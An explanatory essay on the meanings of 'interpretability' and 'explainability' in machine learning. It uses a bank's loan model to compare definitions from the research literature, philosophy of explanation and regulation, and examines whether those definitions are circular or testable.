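# What interpretability and explainability mean, and what makes an explanation good

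## Models, explanations and kinds of definition

Interpretability and explainability both refer to a person's ability to understand how an artificial intelligence system works, or why it gave a particular answer. People want this most where the answers have consequences, as in medical diagnosis or criminal justice, and the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 mentions a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, survey what philosophers have written about interpretability and explainability. They describe interpretability very roughly as the degree to which we understand machine learning algorithms, and they find that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic difference between the two words. Authors define both words in different ways, so it matters whose definition is in use. An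 older philosophical dispute about the nature of explanation and understanding underlies these definitions.

### Models and their weights

A model, in machine learning, is a program that turns inputs into an output by means of adjustable numbers. Take a bank that decides on loans with this formula:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments

The bank approves anyone who scores 4 or more. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000, which enters the formula as 4, scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses the loan. Income and missed payments are the inputs, and the decision is the output. A banker could have picked the numbers 2 and −3 by hand, but in machine learning a procedure finds them from records of past loans. It compares the model's predictions with what the borrowers did and adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the errors, which produces a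 trained model.

A neural network is a more elaborate kind of model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes, inspired by the brain, and defines weights as the numbers that give the strength of the connections. Typically, each node multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero) and sends the result on. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a network of two inputs, two layers of fifty nodes and one output, which has 2 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 = 2,650 weights. Suppose also that the network approves and refuses exactly the same people as the formula did.

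Anyone with the file can read all 2,650 numbers, but few people would say they then understood the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the same situation on a larger scale. Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines. After training, researchers have every weight and can run any experiment they like, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to length, arguing that people have so far understood only what they could state compactly. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a person can keep in mind the three rules that are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set for Go. Beisbart and Räz give a different explanation, that knowing all the parameters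 does not let scientists match the activity of the nodes to features they recognise in the data.

These are separate problems, and the loan network has only one of them. Length is not an obstacle, because what the network does can be written on one line. But a person reading the weights would not find that line, because the penalty for a missed payment is spread over all of them. Some early networks did have readable weights. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) discusses those of McCulloch and Pitts, who set every connection by hand to compute logical functions and so knew what each one was for. No one chooses the weights of a trained network by hand, so no designer can explain what each one is for.

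Language models can now read all of a small network's weights at once, and some researchers have asked whether they can interpret them better than people do. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and with no way to run the networks. Some of its answers were accurate. For networks whose training Ahmed had stopped after three adjustments, the model estimated about three. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of photographs in ten classes, and found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, the model still found this grouping, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, which suggests that it had been taking the class names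 from the collection's usual order. It also mistook a network that classifies satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

Most of these were single runs with one model, and Ahmed does not present them as a refutation of the report that prompted them. In that report, Takehi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra name the game that a small network was trained to play. Ahmed points out that the prompt stated what each input stood for. *WeightBench* (2026), which tests how well language models read, repair and write weights, finds real ability but places it in an "infant phase". A language model can do the arithmetic on a network's weights correctly and still be wrong about what the network is for.

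### What there is to explain

"Explain the model" is an ambiguous request. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) sorts explanations by the part of machine learning they are about. In the loan example, a person might ask about four such parts.

The applicant will probably ask why the bank refused them, which is a question about a single output. Using the formula, the answer is that 8 − 6 is 2 and the bank required 4.

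The whole input-output function is more useful to a regulator, because it determines the decision for every possible applicant. Here, one missed payment offsets 15,000 of income, and an applicant with no missed payments needs an income of 20,000. The same is true of the network, which has the same input-output function.

The formula and the network differ in their internal process. The formula takes two multiplications and a subtraction, while the network takes thousands of multiplications, and someone can know its function without knowing how they combine. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, in which two small networks draw the same picture of a skull by turning the coordinates of each point into a colour. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from the usual kind of training. Because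 the input is only a plane of points, the researchers could also display the behaviour of every internal node as a picture. The evolved network kept different features of the image largely separate, while in the trained network the pieces of a single feature were scattered and interfered with other features. These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis, but one pair is enough to show that two models can share a function completely and differ in process.

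The two skull networks differ because of how training produced each one, which is the remaining thing to explain. A missed payment subtracts 3 rather than 1 because of the past loans and the procedure that fitted the numbers to them. Lillicrap and Kording think that the training process is the part people understand best, and the most useful part to know for anyone who wants to build something similar. But Räz notes that researchers have no satisfactory account of why large networks do well on new cases. These networks have so many adjustable numbers that one would expect them to fit the quirks of their training examples instead.

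Philosophers use two terms that help to keep such requests apart. The explanandum is what is to be explained, and the explanans is what does the explaining. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduced them with the example of a mercury thermometer. When it is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The explanandum is the sentence that describes this. The explanans consists of the sentences that account for it: the heat reaches the glass first, the glass expands and leaves the mercury more room, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Strictly, both terms refer to sentences, although later authors, including Räz, also use "explanandum" for the event itself. Theories of explanation differ on what makes an explanans good.

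In the loan case, the explanandum might be that the bank refused this applicant, and the explanans the formula together with the applicant's two figures. The explanans need not come from the same part of the system as the explanandum. One can explain a refusal by the network's internal steps, or explain the network's function by how training went. Räz concludes that a model's inner workings can matter to people subject to its decisions, although such people are sometimes said to have no interest in them. They may not want the workings explained to them, but the answer to their own question may still depend on the workings. If the bank's old records wrongly listed many repaid loans as defaults, an honest account of a refusal has to mention the training data.

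A longer explanans does not always explain more. One could answer the applicant with all 2,650 weights, the past loans and a log of every training step. Räz denies that such a complete history is an explanation, because nobody can grasp it. On this view, an explanation has to be both based on facts and understandable to people, and these requirements are in tension because leaving out or simplifying anything for the listener makes the explanation less accurate.

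So far the discussion has been about understanding the model. A bank may also want to use the model to understand borrowers. Someone can follow the formula perfectly and learn nothing about why people fail to repay, for instance if a banker made the numbers up. Whether people can learn about the world from a model they don't understand is disputed. Beisbart and Räz report the view of de Regt and Dieks that scientific understanding needs intelligible means, which would rule out learning much about the world from a model that nobody understands. They contrast this with Sullivan's argument about a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer. Sullivan argues that the limiting factor is "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to the thing modelled. On this view, scientists who have good grounds for the link can learn about melanoma from a network whose workings they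 know only in outline.

A case from brain research partly challenges Sullivan's argument. *Interpretable weight-space programming* reports that neuroscientists have large networks that predict how the brain responds to images or text, but the networks are hard to interpret, so it is hard to say which features of the image or text the brain is responding to. When the researchers built readable models for the same kind of task, the readability helped them find a confound in the data. The case also fits Sullivan's argument in part, because the fault they found was in the link between model and brain.

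### Four kinds of definition

Asking why the bank refused a loan is a request for an explanation, while asking what "interpretable" means is a request for a definition. Hempel and Oppenheim explain in a footnote that they chose the word "explanandum" over the more customary "explicandum" because they wanted to reserve the latter for clarifying the meaning of a word. Definitions serve different purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) stresses that the standards for judging them differ accordingly. A deliberately crude example can show how: "An interpretable model is one with fewer than ten weights." Under this definition, the loan formula is interpretable but the network is not.

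If we read the sentence as a dictionary definition, it is a claim about how people use the word. That claim is wrong, because a formula with three weights whose inputs mean nothing to anybody is a counterexample. A dictionary definition also has to leave the reader able to use the word, so it fails if it explains the word only through others that the reader understands no better. People often make this complaint about definitions of interpretability.

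A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning regardless of what it meant before. If the bank's lawyers write the specimen into a contract as a stipulation, counterexamples from ordinary usage are irrelevant, but the definition may still leave cases undecided (is the pass mark of 4 a weight?). Someone may also try to draw factual conclusions from it. It follows from the contract that the loan formula is "interpretable", but not that even one applicant can follow it, and an author who infers the second from the first is relying on the word's old meaning again. The opposite fault is to stipulate a meaning when the task is to clarify words already in use. Beisbart and Räz call one proposed way of separating interpretability from explainability "rather stipulative", which is a criticism only because the proposal had that task.

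Explication, the method of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, lies between reporting a word's usage and decreeing its meaning. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the redefinition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, which kept the other eight planets and much of the earlier usage but was far clearer. Carnap asked for exactness, similarity to the old concept in the uses that matter, fruitfulness in further inquiry and, once those are secured, simplicity. An explication can therefore depart from ordinary speech, as biologists rightly did when they stopped counting whales as fish, but it fails if it doesn't serve its purpose. The ten-weight definition is exact and simple, but if the purpose is to let applicants contest a refusal, nothing shows that the number of weights has much to do with it.

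Peter Strawson complained more generally that to replace a concept is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap recounts. Carnap answered that in many cases the original problem came from loose language and deserved to disappear. That may be true of some puzzles, but it is a poor answer to the refused applicant, whose question was clear enough.

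An operational definition defines a concept by a procedure for measuring it. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and so had reason to ask what "pressure" meant at that point. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations. Psychologists adopted the practice, and Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, gives the standard classroom example of a researcher who cannot measure anger directly, so measures loudness of voice or blood pressure and takes that as the definition of anger.

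The specimen works as an operational definition, since anyone can count weights and everyone will get the same number. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) collects objections that fully apply to it. A measuring procedure covers only part of what a word means. If the procedure is the whole meaning, it measures the right thing by definition, and nobody can question whether it does. Each new procedure also creates a new concept, so timing how long applicants need to predict a decision would define a second kind of interpretability. Bridgman accepted this last consequence for length, holding that the distance to a star and the distance to a goal post are different kinds of thing, but he later conceded that equating meaning with operations, taken out of context, went too far. From the 1950s, psychologists also treated their operational definitions more modestly,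 as provisional signs of what they wanted to measure. On that reading, a count of weights may be a perfectly good sign of interpretability, provided that someone can say what interpretability is apart from the count.

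## How the definitions refer to one another

When researchers don't define interpretability by counting weights, they usually define it with another word for understanding. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) drew on Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret" to define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Later surveys often repeat this definition. To apply it to the bank's loan network, we would need to know what counts as explaining the 2,650 weights and which terms are understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and they offer none for "understandable".

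### Where each definition leads

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses the same phrase to define "explanation" and "interpretable". The paper introduced LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions of any model. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that provide "qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the input relate to the output. They then say that an essential criterion for explanations is that they be interpretable, which they also define as providing "qualitative understanding". The criterion therefore repeats the definition, although their comments on it add, mainly, that interpretability depends on the audience.

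The mathematics of LIME is more definite. Among the candidate explanations *g*, it picks the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly *g* matches the model *f* near the input (π sets what counts as near), and Ω measures how complex *g* is, for example by its number of non-zero weights. Anyone can count those. But Ribeiro and colleagues call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", and they want it "low enough to be interpretable by humans". In practice they fix a maximum number of words or image patches and leave better choices to future work. The number is countable, and the reason for choosing it still depends on the undefined word.

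Neither paper is circular on its own, but combining them creates a circle, because interpretability is then the ability to explain, and an explanation has to be interpretable. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from the field of explainable AI (XAI), and its table contains a pair that is even more directly circular. Lundberg and Lee call an explanation an "interpretable approximation" of a complex model, while Lakkaraju and colleagues say that interpretability "quantifies how easy it is to understand and reason about the explanation".

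Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, also make interpretability a property of explanations, which they judge by interpretability and completeness. They say the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals "in a way that is understandable to humans", which requires descriptions simple enough for a person to understand. Completeness concerns accuracy, and they say an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This second definition is more useful because one could test whether an explanation does this without first settling what "understandable" means.

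Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, equates interpretability with explainability and defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller credits this wording to a survey by Biran and Cotton. Other authors quote a different sentence from the same survey, according to which systems are interpretable if a human can understand their operations, by introspection or through an explanation. The two definitions are not equivalent, because in the loan example an applicant may well understand the cause of the refusal (two missed payments) while nobody understands the network's operations. Miller defines an explanation without using any of these related terms, as an answer to a why-question, but leaves open what it takes for the observer to understand the answer.

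Ordinary dictionaries may define the main terms better. *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) collects the entries for these terms from three dictionaries.

| Word | Cambridge | Oxford | Longman |
|---|---|---|---|
| interpret | "to decide what the intended meaning of something is" | "to explain" (among other senses) | "to explain the meaning of something" |
| explain | "to make something clear or easy to understand" | "to make plain or intelligible" | to tell someone in a way that is "clear or easy to understand" |
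| intelligible | "clear enough to be understood" | "capable of being understood; comprehensible" | "easily understood" |
| transparent | "clear and easy to understand" | "easily seen through, recognized, understood" | "clear and easy to understand" |

In the Oxford column, one sense of "interpret" is "to explain", to explain is to make intelligible, and "intelligible" means capable of being understood. Clinciu and Hastie give no entry for "understand", so the chain stops there without returning to "interpret". The only circular definition in their collection is Oxford's entry for "explain", which begins with "to provide an explanation for something". *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) likewise traces "interpret" to "explain" to "comprehensible" in the American Heritage Dictionary, and concludes that "interpret" and "explain" are synonyms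 in English. Cambridge instead defines "interpret" in terms of intended meaning, which suits a poem or a contract but helps little with a trained network, because nobody intended anything by a particular weight.

The dictionaries are therefore less circular than they are reputed to be. Most of their entries lead in one direction and end at "understand". A dictionary can rely on its readers to know how to use that word, but they may not know how to apply it to a neural network.

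### How people use the words

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people who work with language-processing systems, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. They asked what each person meant by "interpretability" and "explainability". Seven said that the words are interchangeable. Yet ten of the fifteen said that interpretability is about understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten said that explainability is about the model's output regardless of those workings. Since seven and ten add up to more than fifteen, at least two people must have called the words interchangeable while also linking interpretability to the model's inner workings. The sample is small, and the researchers had approached 94 people to get it, so the proportions are weak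 evidence about the profession at large. Still, the overlap suggests that people can see a distinction between the terms and not bother to observe it.

Authors who insist on a distinction often draw it in opposite directions. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed earlier definitions and proposed that interpretability means looking at the model, to see how inputs relate to outputs, while explainability means looking inside it. Most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said the reverse. Authors also disagree about which concept includes which. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, compares definitions, one of which makes explainability broader than interpretability, whereas Habiba and colleagues find two papers in which interpretability is broader. Beaudouin and colleagues place explainability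 within transparency and cite others who do the opposite, but they don't think these differences are important in themselves. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, however, argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements.

Habiba and colleagues put Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition in quotation marks twice but, in a small slip, give it once with "understandable terms" and once with "intelligible words". Their argument works with either version, which shows how freely the words replace one another.

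Exact definitions might matter more in laws and standards, since somebody has to comply with them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines 68 terms in its third article, but neither interpretability nor explainability is among them. Article 13 nevertheless requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output". Another article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. The Act counts most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these provisions concern networks like the bank's. The provisions also list information that providers must supply, such as the system's purpose and level of accuracy, and an inspector can check whether it is there. But the definitions don't help an inspector decide whether a loan officer can interpret the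 output. Industry interviewees in a study by Dhaini and colleagues reported this kind of difficulty in identifying what the Act requires of them.

The international standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the "important factors influencing" its results in a way "that humans can understand". This improves on the dictionary definitions in one respect, since it specifies what the system has to express. For the loan network, the factors are income and missed payments, and someone can confirm their influence by changing them and seeing whether the decision changes. But like the other definitions, this one still relies on the word "understand".

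### Circularity, vagueness and disagreement

Complaints about this vocabulary often fail to distinguish between circular definitions, definitions that rely on undefined words, and definitions that depend on one another in only one direction. Palacio and colleagues describe circular definitions of "explanation" that refer to interpretation and understanding, "which are, in turn, left undefined". A definition that ends in an undefined word is incomplete but not circular, because it never leads back to the word being defined. They also say that the dictionary entries for "interpretation" lead to an inexorable circle because they rely on "explanation", but their own table shows that the dependence runs only one way. Merriam-Webster, for instance, defines "explanation" as the act of making something "plain or understandable", without mentioning interpretation.

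A definition can avoid circularity and still be vague, meaning that it lacks a clear boundary. For example, "understandable to a human" does not specify which human, how much of the model they must understand, or how long they may take. Ribeiro and colleagues note that machine learning practitioners may be able to interpret small Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other, while other people may prefer a short list of weighted factors.

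Two definitions can disagree even if both are clear enough to apply and neither is circular. Suppose that one bank calls a model interpretable if it has fewer than ten weights, and another does so if a loan officer can work out a decision within a minute. The banks will classify some models differently.

The faults also need different remedies. If everyone adopted Doshi-Velez and Kim's sentence, the disagreement about the definition would end, but a regulator would know no better than before how to examine the loan network. Palacio and colleagues try to break the circle. They define an explanation as a process of describing facts "such that it facilitates the understanding" of something related to them, and interpretation as the assignment of meaning to an explanation. This removes the circularity, because "explanation" no longer depends on "interpretation", but the definition is still vague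 because it relies on "understanding". *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) likewise builds its vocabulary on a single term and defines explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". This vocabulary is orderly but gives very little help in deciding whether the bank's network is explainable.

### Whether the circle does harm

Suppose the bank tells a regulator that its network is interpretable. When the regulator asks what that means, the bank says it can explain the network. Pressed again, it says that its explanations are understandable, and then that people can interpret them. Nobody can test the bank's claim, because the bank hasn't named any observation that would show it is false.

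Research practice gives this worry some support. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new method of explanation, one in three evaluated it only by anecdote, typically by showing a few examples that look reasonable, and one in five ran a study with users. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They thought it a reasonable first check, since people are the right judges of what people find understandable, but pointed out that it leaves comparisons undecided. If one model uses few features and another uses few prototypes, which are stored examples to which it compares each new case, nobody can say from the definition which is more interpretable.

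However, these figures don't show that circular definitions cause weak testing. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation of a model's workings "in human-understandable terms", so their definition is circular too. Yet they divided the quality of explanations into twelve properties, such as compactness and correctness, and collected quantitative tests for them. Their work suggests that a circular definition does not prevent testing if someone also specifies what to measure. Palacio and colleagues take a warning from a neighbouring field, the study of adversarial attacks, where tiny changes to an image make a model misclassify it. Researchers there proposed many defences without agreeing on what an attacker could do, and others quickly showed that many of the defences were ineffective. Loose terms did harm in that case, but they were vague about the attacker rather than circular.

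There is also a general argument that circular definitions can be harmless. A dictionary defines each of its finitely many words using other words, so anyone who keeps looking words up will eventually return to one they have already seen, unless some words have no entry. People still learn from dictionaries because they learned some words in other ways. Some concepts may also be definable only together. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define "point" and "line" only through statements that relate them, such as the statement that any two points lie on exactly one line. These statements restrict what points and lines can be. "Interpretable means explainable" also relates two terms, but it rules out nothing unless one of them has some further connection to the world.

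The best-known complaint about a circle of this kind is in W. V. Quine's 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true by virtue of meaning alone, as "no bachelor is married" seems to be. Quine asked what makes a statement analytic. This one is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, so synonymy must be explained next. One proposal is that two expressions are synonyms if replacing one with the other never turns a true sentence false. But suppose that every creature with a heart has kidneys, and every creature with kidneys has a heart. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test in ordinary sentences, though they differ in meaning. Sentences containing "necessarily" separate them, since it is necessary that creatures with a heart have a heart, but not that they have kidneys. However, understanding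 "necessarily" here already requires the idea of an analytic statement. Quine compared the argument to "a closed curve in space" and concluded that nobody had drawn a boundary between analytic and factual statements.

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that Quine was asking too much. Few interesting words have a definition that avoids all their close relatives, and "morally wrong" would fail along with "analytic". They also pointed out that people who use "analytic" largely agree on how to apply it to new sentences, not just to sentences from a memorised list. This agreement is evidence of a distinction, whether or not anyone can define it. One can also teach the distinction by examples, without using any word from the circle. If someone says that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, we don't believe it, but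 we know what it would be like for it to be true. If they say that the three-year-old is an adult, we don't know what they could mean.

The reply carries over to interpretability quite well at first. Most people who see the loan formula beside the list of 2,650 weights will grasp what the formula has that the list lacks. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) takes this attitude. It grants that there is no consensus on exact definitions, but holds that "a fuzzy notion of what they mean is not a subject in dispute", and uses the two words interchangeably. In philosophy, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) openly defines interpretability in terms of explanation and then divides it into kinds.

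Explanations can be useful without a definition of "interpretable". Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with atheism, so the classifier could not be expected to do well on posts from elsewhere.

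But Grice and Strawson relied on agreement about new cases, and agreement about interpretability weakens between the extremes. Decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a standard example of an interpretable model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) counts them as uninterpretable when their questions are about individual pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly refuse to call linear models interpretable as a class, because no user can follow one in which thousands of features matter. These are the cases in which a regulator or a researcher would want the word to decide something. Grice and Strawson's argument also defends less than the bank needs. It supports the view that "interpretable" has a meaning, and a meaningful claim can still go untested, or be false. (Maya Krishnan draws a more radical conclusion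 and would have researchers pursue the aims behind the word directly.)

This circularity does little harm unless people support a claim with a definition in which no word connects to anything a sceptic could check.

### The substitution test

We can test a definition by substituting it for the word it defines in a claim such as "the loan network is interpretable". If the definition contains a related word, we replace that with its own definition, and continue until someone could check the claim without using any such word. The related words include "explain", "understand", "comprehensible", "intelligible" and "transparent", as well as looser terms such as "insight" and "make sense of". A definition fails if the substitutions lead back to the original word, or if they stop at a word like "understandable" with no way to tell when it applies.

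Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition fails as it stands. If we replace its terms with their definitions, "the bank can explain the network to a human" becomes "the bank can make it intelligible", then "the bank can make it capable of being understood", which leaves "understood" undefined. They seem to have seen this, since they treat the dictionary definition as a starting point and propose experiments from which to derive operational definitions. In one, people receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output.

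Gilpin and colleagues' definition of completeness passes the test because a researcher could measure completeness without knowing the word "interpretability". The researcher could give people the bank's description of its network, show them fifty new applicants, and count how many of the network's decisions they predict correctly. The paper's definition of interpretability fails because it requires descriptions simple enough to understand but gives no measure of simplicity.

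Some definitions can be tested only in part. For the ISO standard's definition, experiments can test the "factors influencing" the results, but not whether humans understand how the system expresses them, until someone adds a measure of that understanding. The number of non-zero weights in Ribeiro and colleagues' definition can be checked, but the claim that a given number is low enough for people to interpret needs evidence about people.

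Recent formal work tries to define interpretability without related words such as "understandable". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) starts from how people communicate a concept such as red. They have to agree on which examples the word covers and which word fits a given example, and researchers can check this by showing people examples and recording their answers. The paper then requires the translation from a model's internal variables into concepts to preserve those concepts. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* adds that the translation must use only concepts the user has. Most loan officers have concepts of income and missed payments, but nobody looking at a photograph thinks in terms of the brightness of a single pixel. People may still disagree about whether agreement on concepts is all they want from understanding, but they would at least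 be disagreeing about something definite.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. The ten-weight definition is easy to check because it passes in a single step, but that does not make it useful to the refused applicant.

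## Definitions that give the two words different meanings

Some authors think the confusion arises because people use "interpretability" and "explainability" for several different things, so they give each word its own meaning. They disagree about what those meanings should be, partly because some start from explanations, some from models, and some from the people who have to act on an output.

### Explanations that nobody understands

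Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, but that people struggle to understand the explanations. Their example is an eighteen-layer network, trained on 41,479 images, that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In use at a hospital, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time.

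Suppose a patient asks why the network classified her image as dense. Erasmus and colleagues hold that a complete answer exists. It lists every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The classification can be deduced from these. On one long-established view, deducing a result from laws and particular facts in this way explains it. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the classification can also be explained on three other accounts, in which an explanation cites statistical laws, causal processes or the parts of a mechanism.

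Their main thesis is that adding complexity never makes anything less explainable. If someone replaces one law in an explanation with ten more detailed laws that together imply it, the conclusion still follows, so the result is still an explanation, although fewer people can understand it. Likewise, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Understanding also depends on the person. Someone who understands a thing must have an explanation of it, but a person can have an explanation without understanding it.

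By this reasoning, the loan network's 2,650 weights and the applicant's two figures explain the refusal. Räz would disagree, because he denies that an account nobody can grasp is an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their thesis counts many bad explanations as explanations, but reply that something has to be an explanation before anyone can judge whether it is a good one.

The thesis also depends on which accounts of explanation one considers. In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya replies that its defenders overlooked the unificationist account, on which, roughly, to explain is to derive many different facts from a few patterns of argument. In their answer, Erasmus and Brunet describe the objection as the claim that the thesis is false on this account. The objection is understandable, since a list of weights that accounts only for one network's outputs unifies very little.

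Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways.

A partial interpretation keeps some part of the original explanation. Usually it keeps the explanandum and gives a new explanans, but it may also keep both and replace a long proof with a shorter one. A total interpretation changes every part. For example, an explanation of the mammogram network might use a variable *v* throughout, even in the statement of what it explains. If someone discovers that *v* stands for white tissue in the image, replacing *v* with "white tissue" everywhere is a total interpretation.

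The difference between local and global interpretations concerns how many cases they cover. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that it computes

h(x) = |x|

and gives 1 for both 1 and −1. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler rule f(x) = x. The outputs that *f* explains are a subset of those that *h* explains, which makes the explanation using *f* local relative to the one using *h*. It is exactly right within its range, but anyone who applies it to −1 will get −1 instead of 1.

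Finally, an interpretation can be approximate or isomorphic. An approximate one replaces the network *f* with a more understandable function *g* that gives similar outputs, for example by keeping the sum of (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs small. LIME's explanations are both local and approximate. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the content and changes the form, much as a translation does. The line between the two is not sharp, since a decision tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes. But the trees that closely match useful networks tend to be very large. As the match improves, the tree leaves out less, until its only advantage is that people may find trees more familiar. The loan formula is unusual in that it matches the network's outputs exactly and is also short.

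### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses explainable machine learning to mean building a second model that imitates a black box, a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model. Its designers have constrained its form so that it is "useful to someone, or obeys structural knowledge of the domain". For example, they may require a loan score never to fall when income rises.

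Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and the company does not publish the formula. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative from records in Florida, which consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, the two tools had similar error rates. To find such a list, CORELS minimises

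share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The rule list is therefore the model itself, and nobody has to check whether it matches something more complicated.

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

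A second model that accurately predicts a black box's outputs may still use different information. In the data that Rudin discusses, criminal history and age are correlated with race, so the second model could rely on race even if the black box never used it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which Rudin thinks was a mistake for this reason. Other explanations are correct but leave out too much. A map of the parts of a photograph that a network relies on can look the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so it cannot explain why the network chose one of them. Rudin would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

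The argument from imperfect matching is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can leave cases out without being wrong about the ones it covers, as long as its users know where it stops applying. For example, the rule f(x) = x differs from |x| but is exactly right for every positive number. Rudin's conclusion does hold for the loan network, since the formula matches the network completely and the bank therefore has no reason to keep the network.

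A simple model can replace a black box only where it performs well enough. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many interesting problems have no adequate simple model, and it cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin, however, has worked on many applications in medicine, criminal justice and finance without finding a high-stakes decision that required a black box. In a project to predict failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to understand the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. Most of this experience is with tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, and Rudin accepts that deep networks have major advantages with images.

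### Kinds of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes interpretability the broader category and divides it into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. Lipton therefore counts post hoc explanation as a kind of interpretability, while Rudin contrasts the two. Post hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, and similar past cases. They are also the only kind people give for their own decisions, since people don't justify their choices by describing their brain activity.

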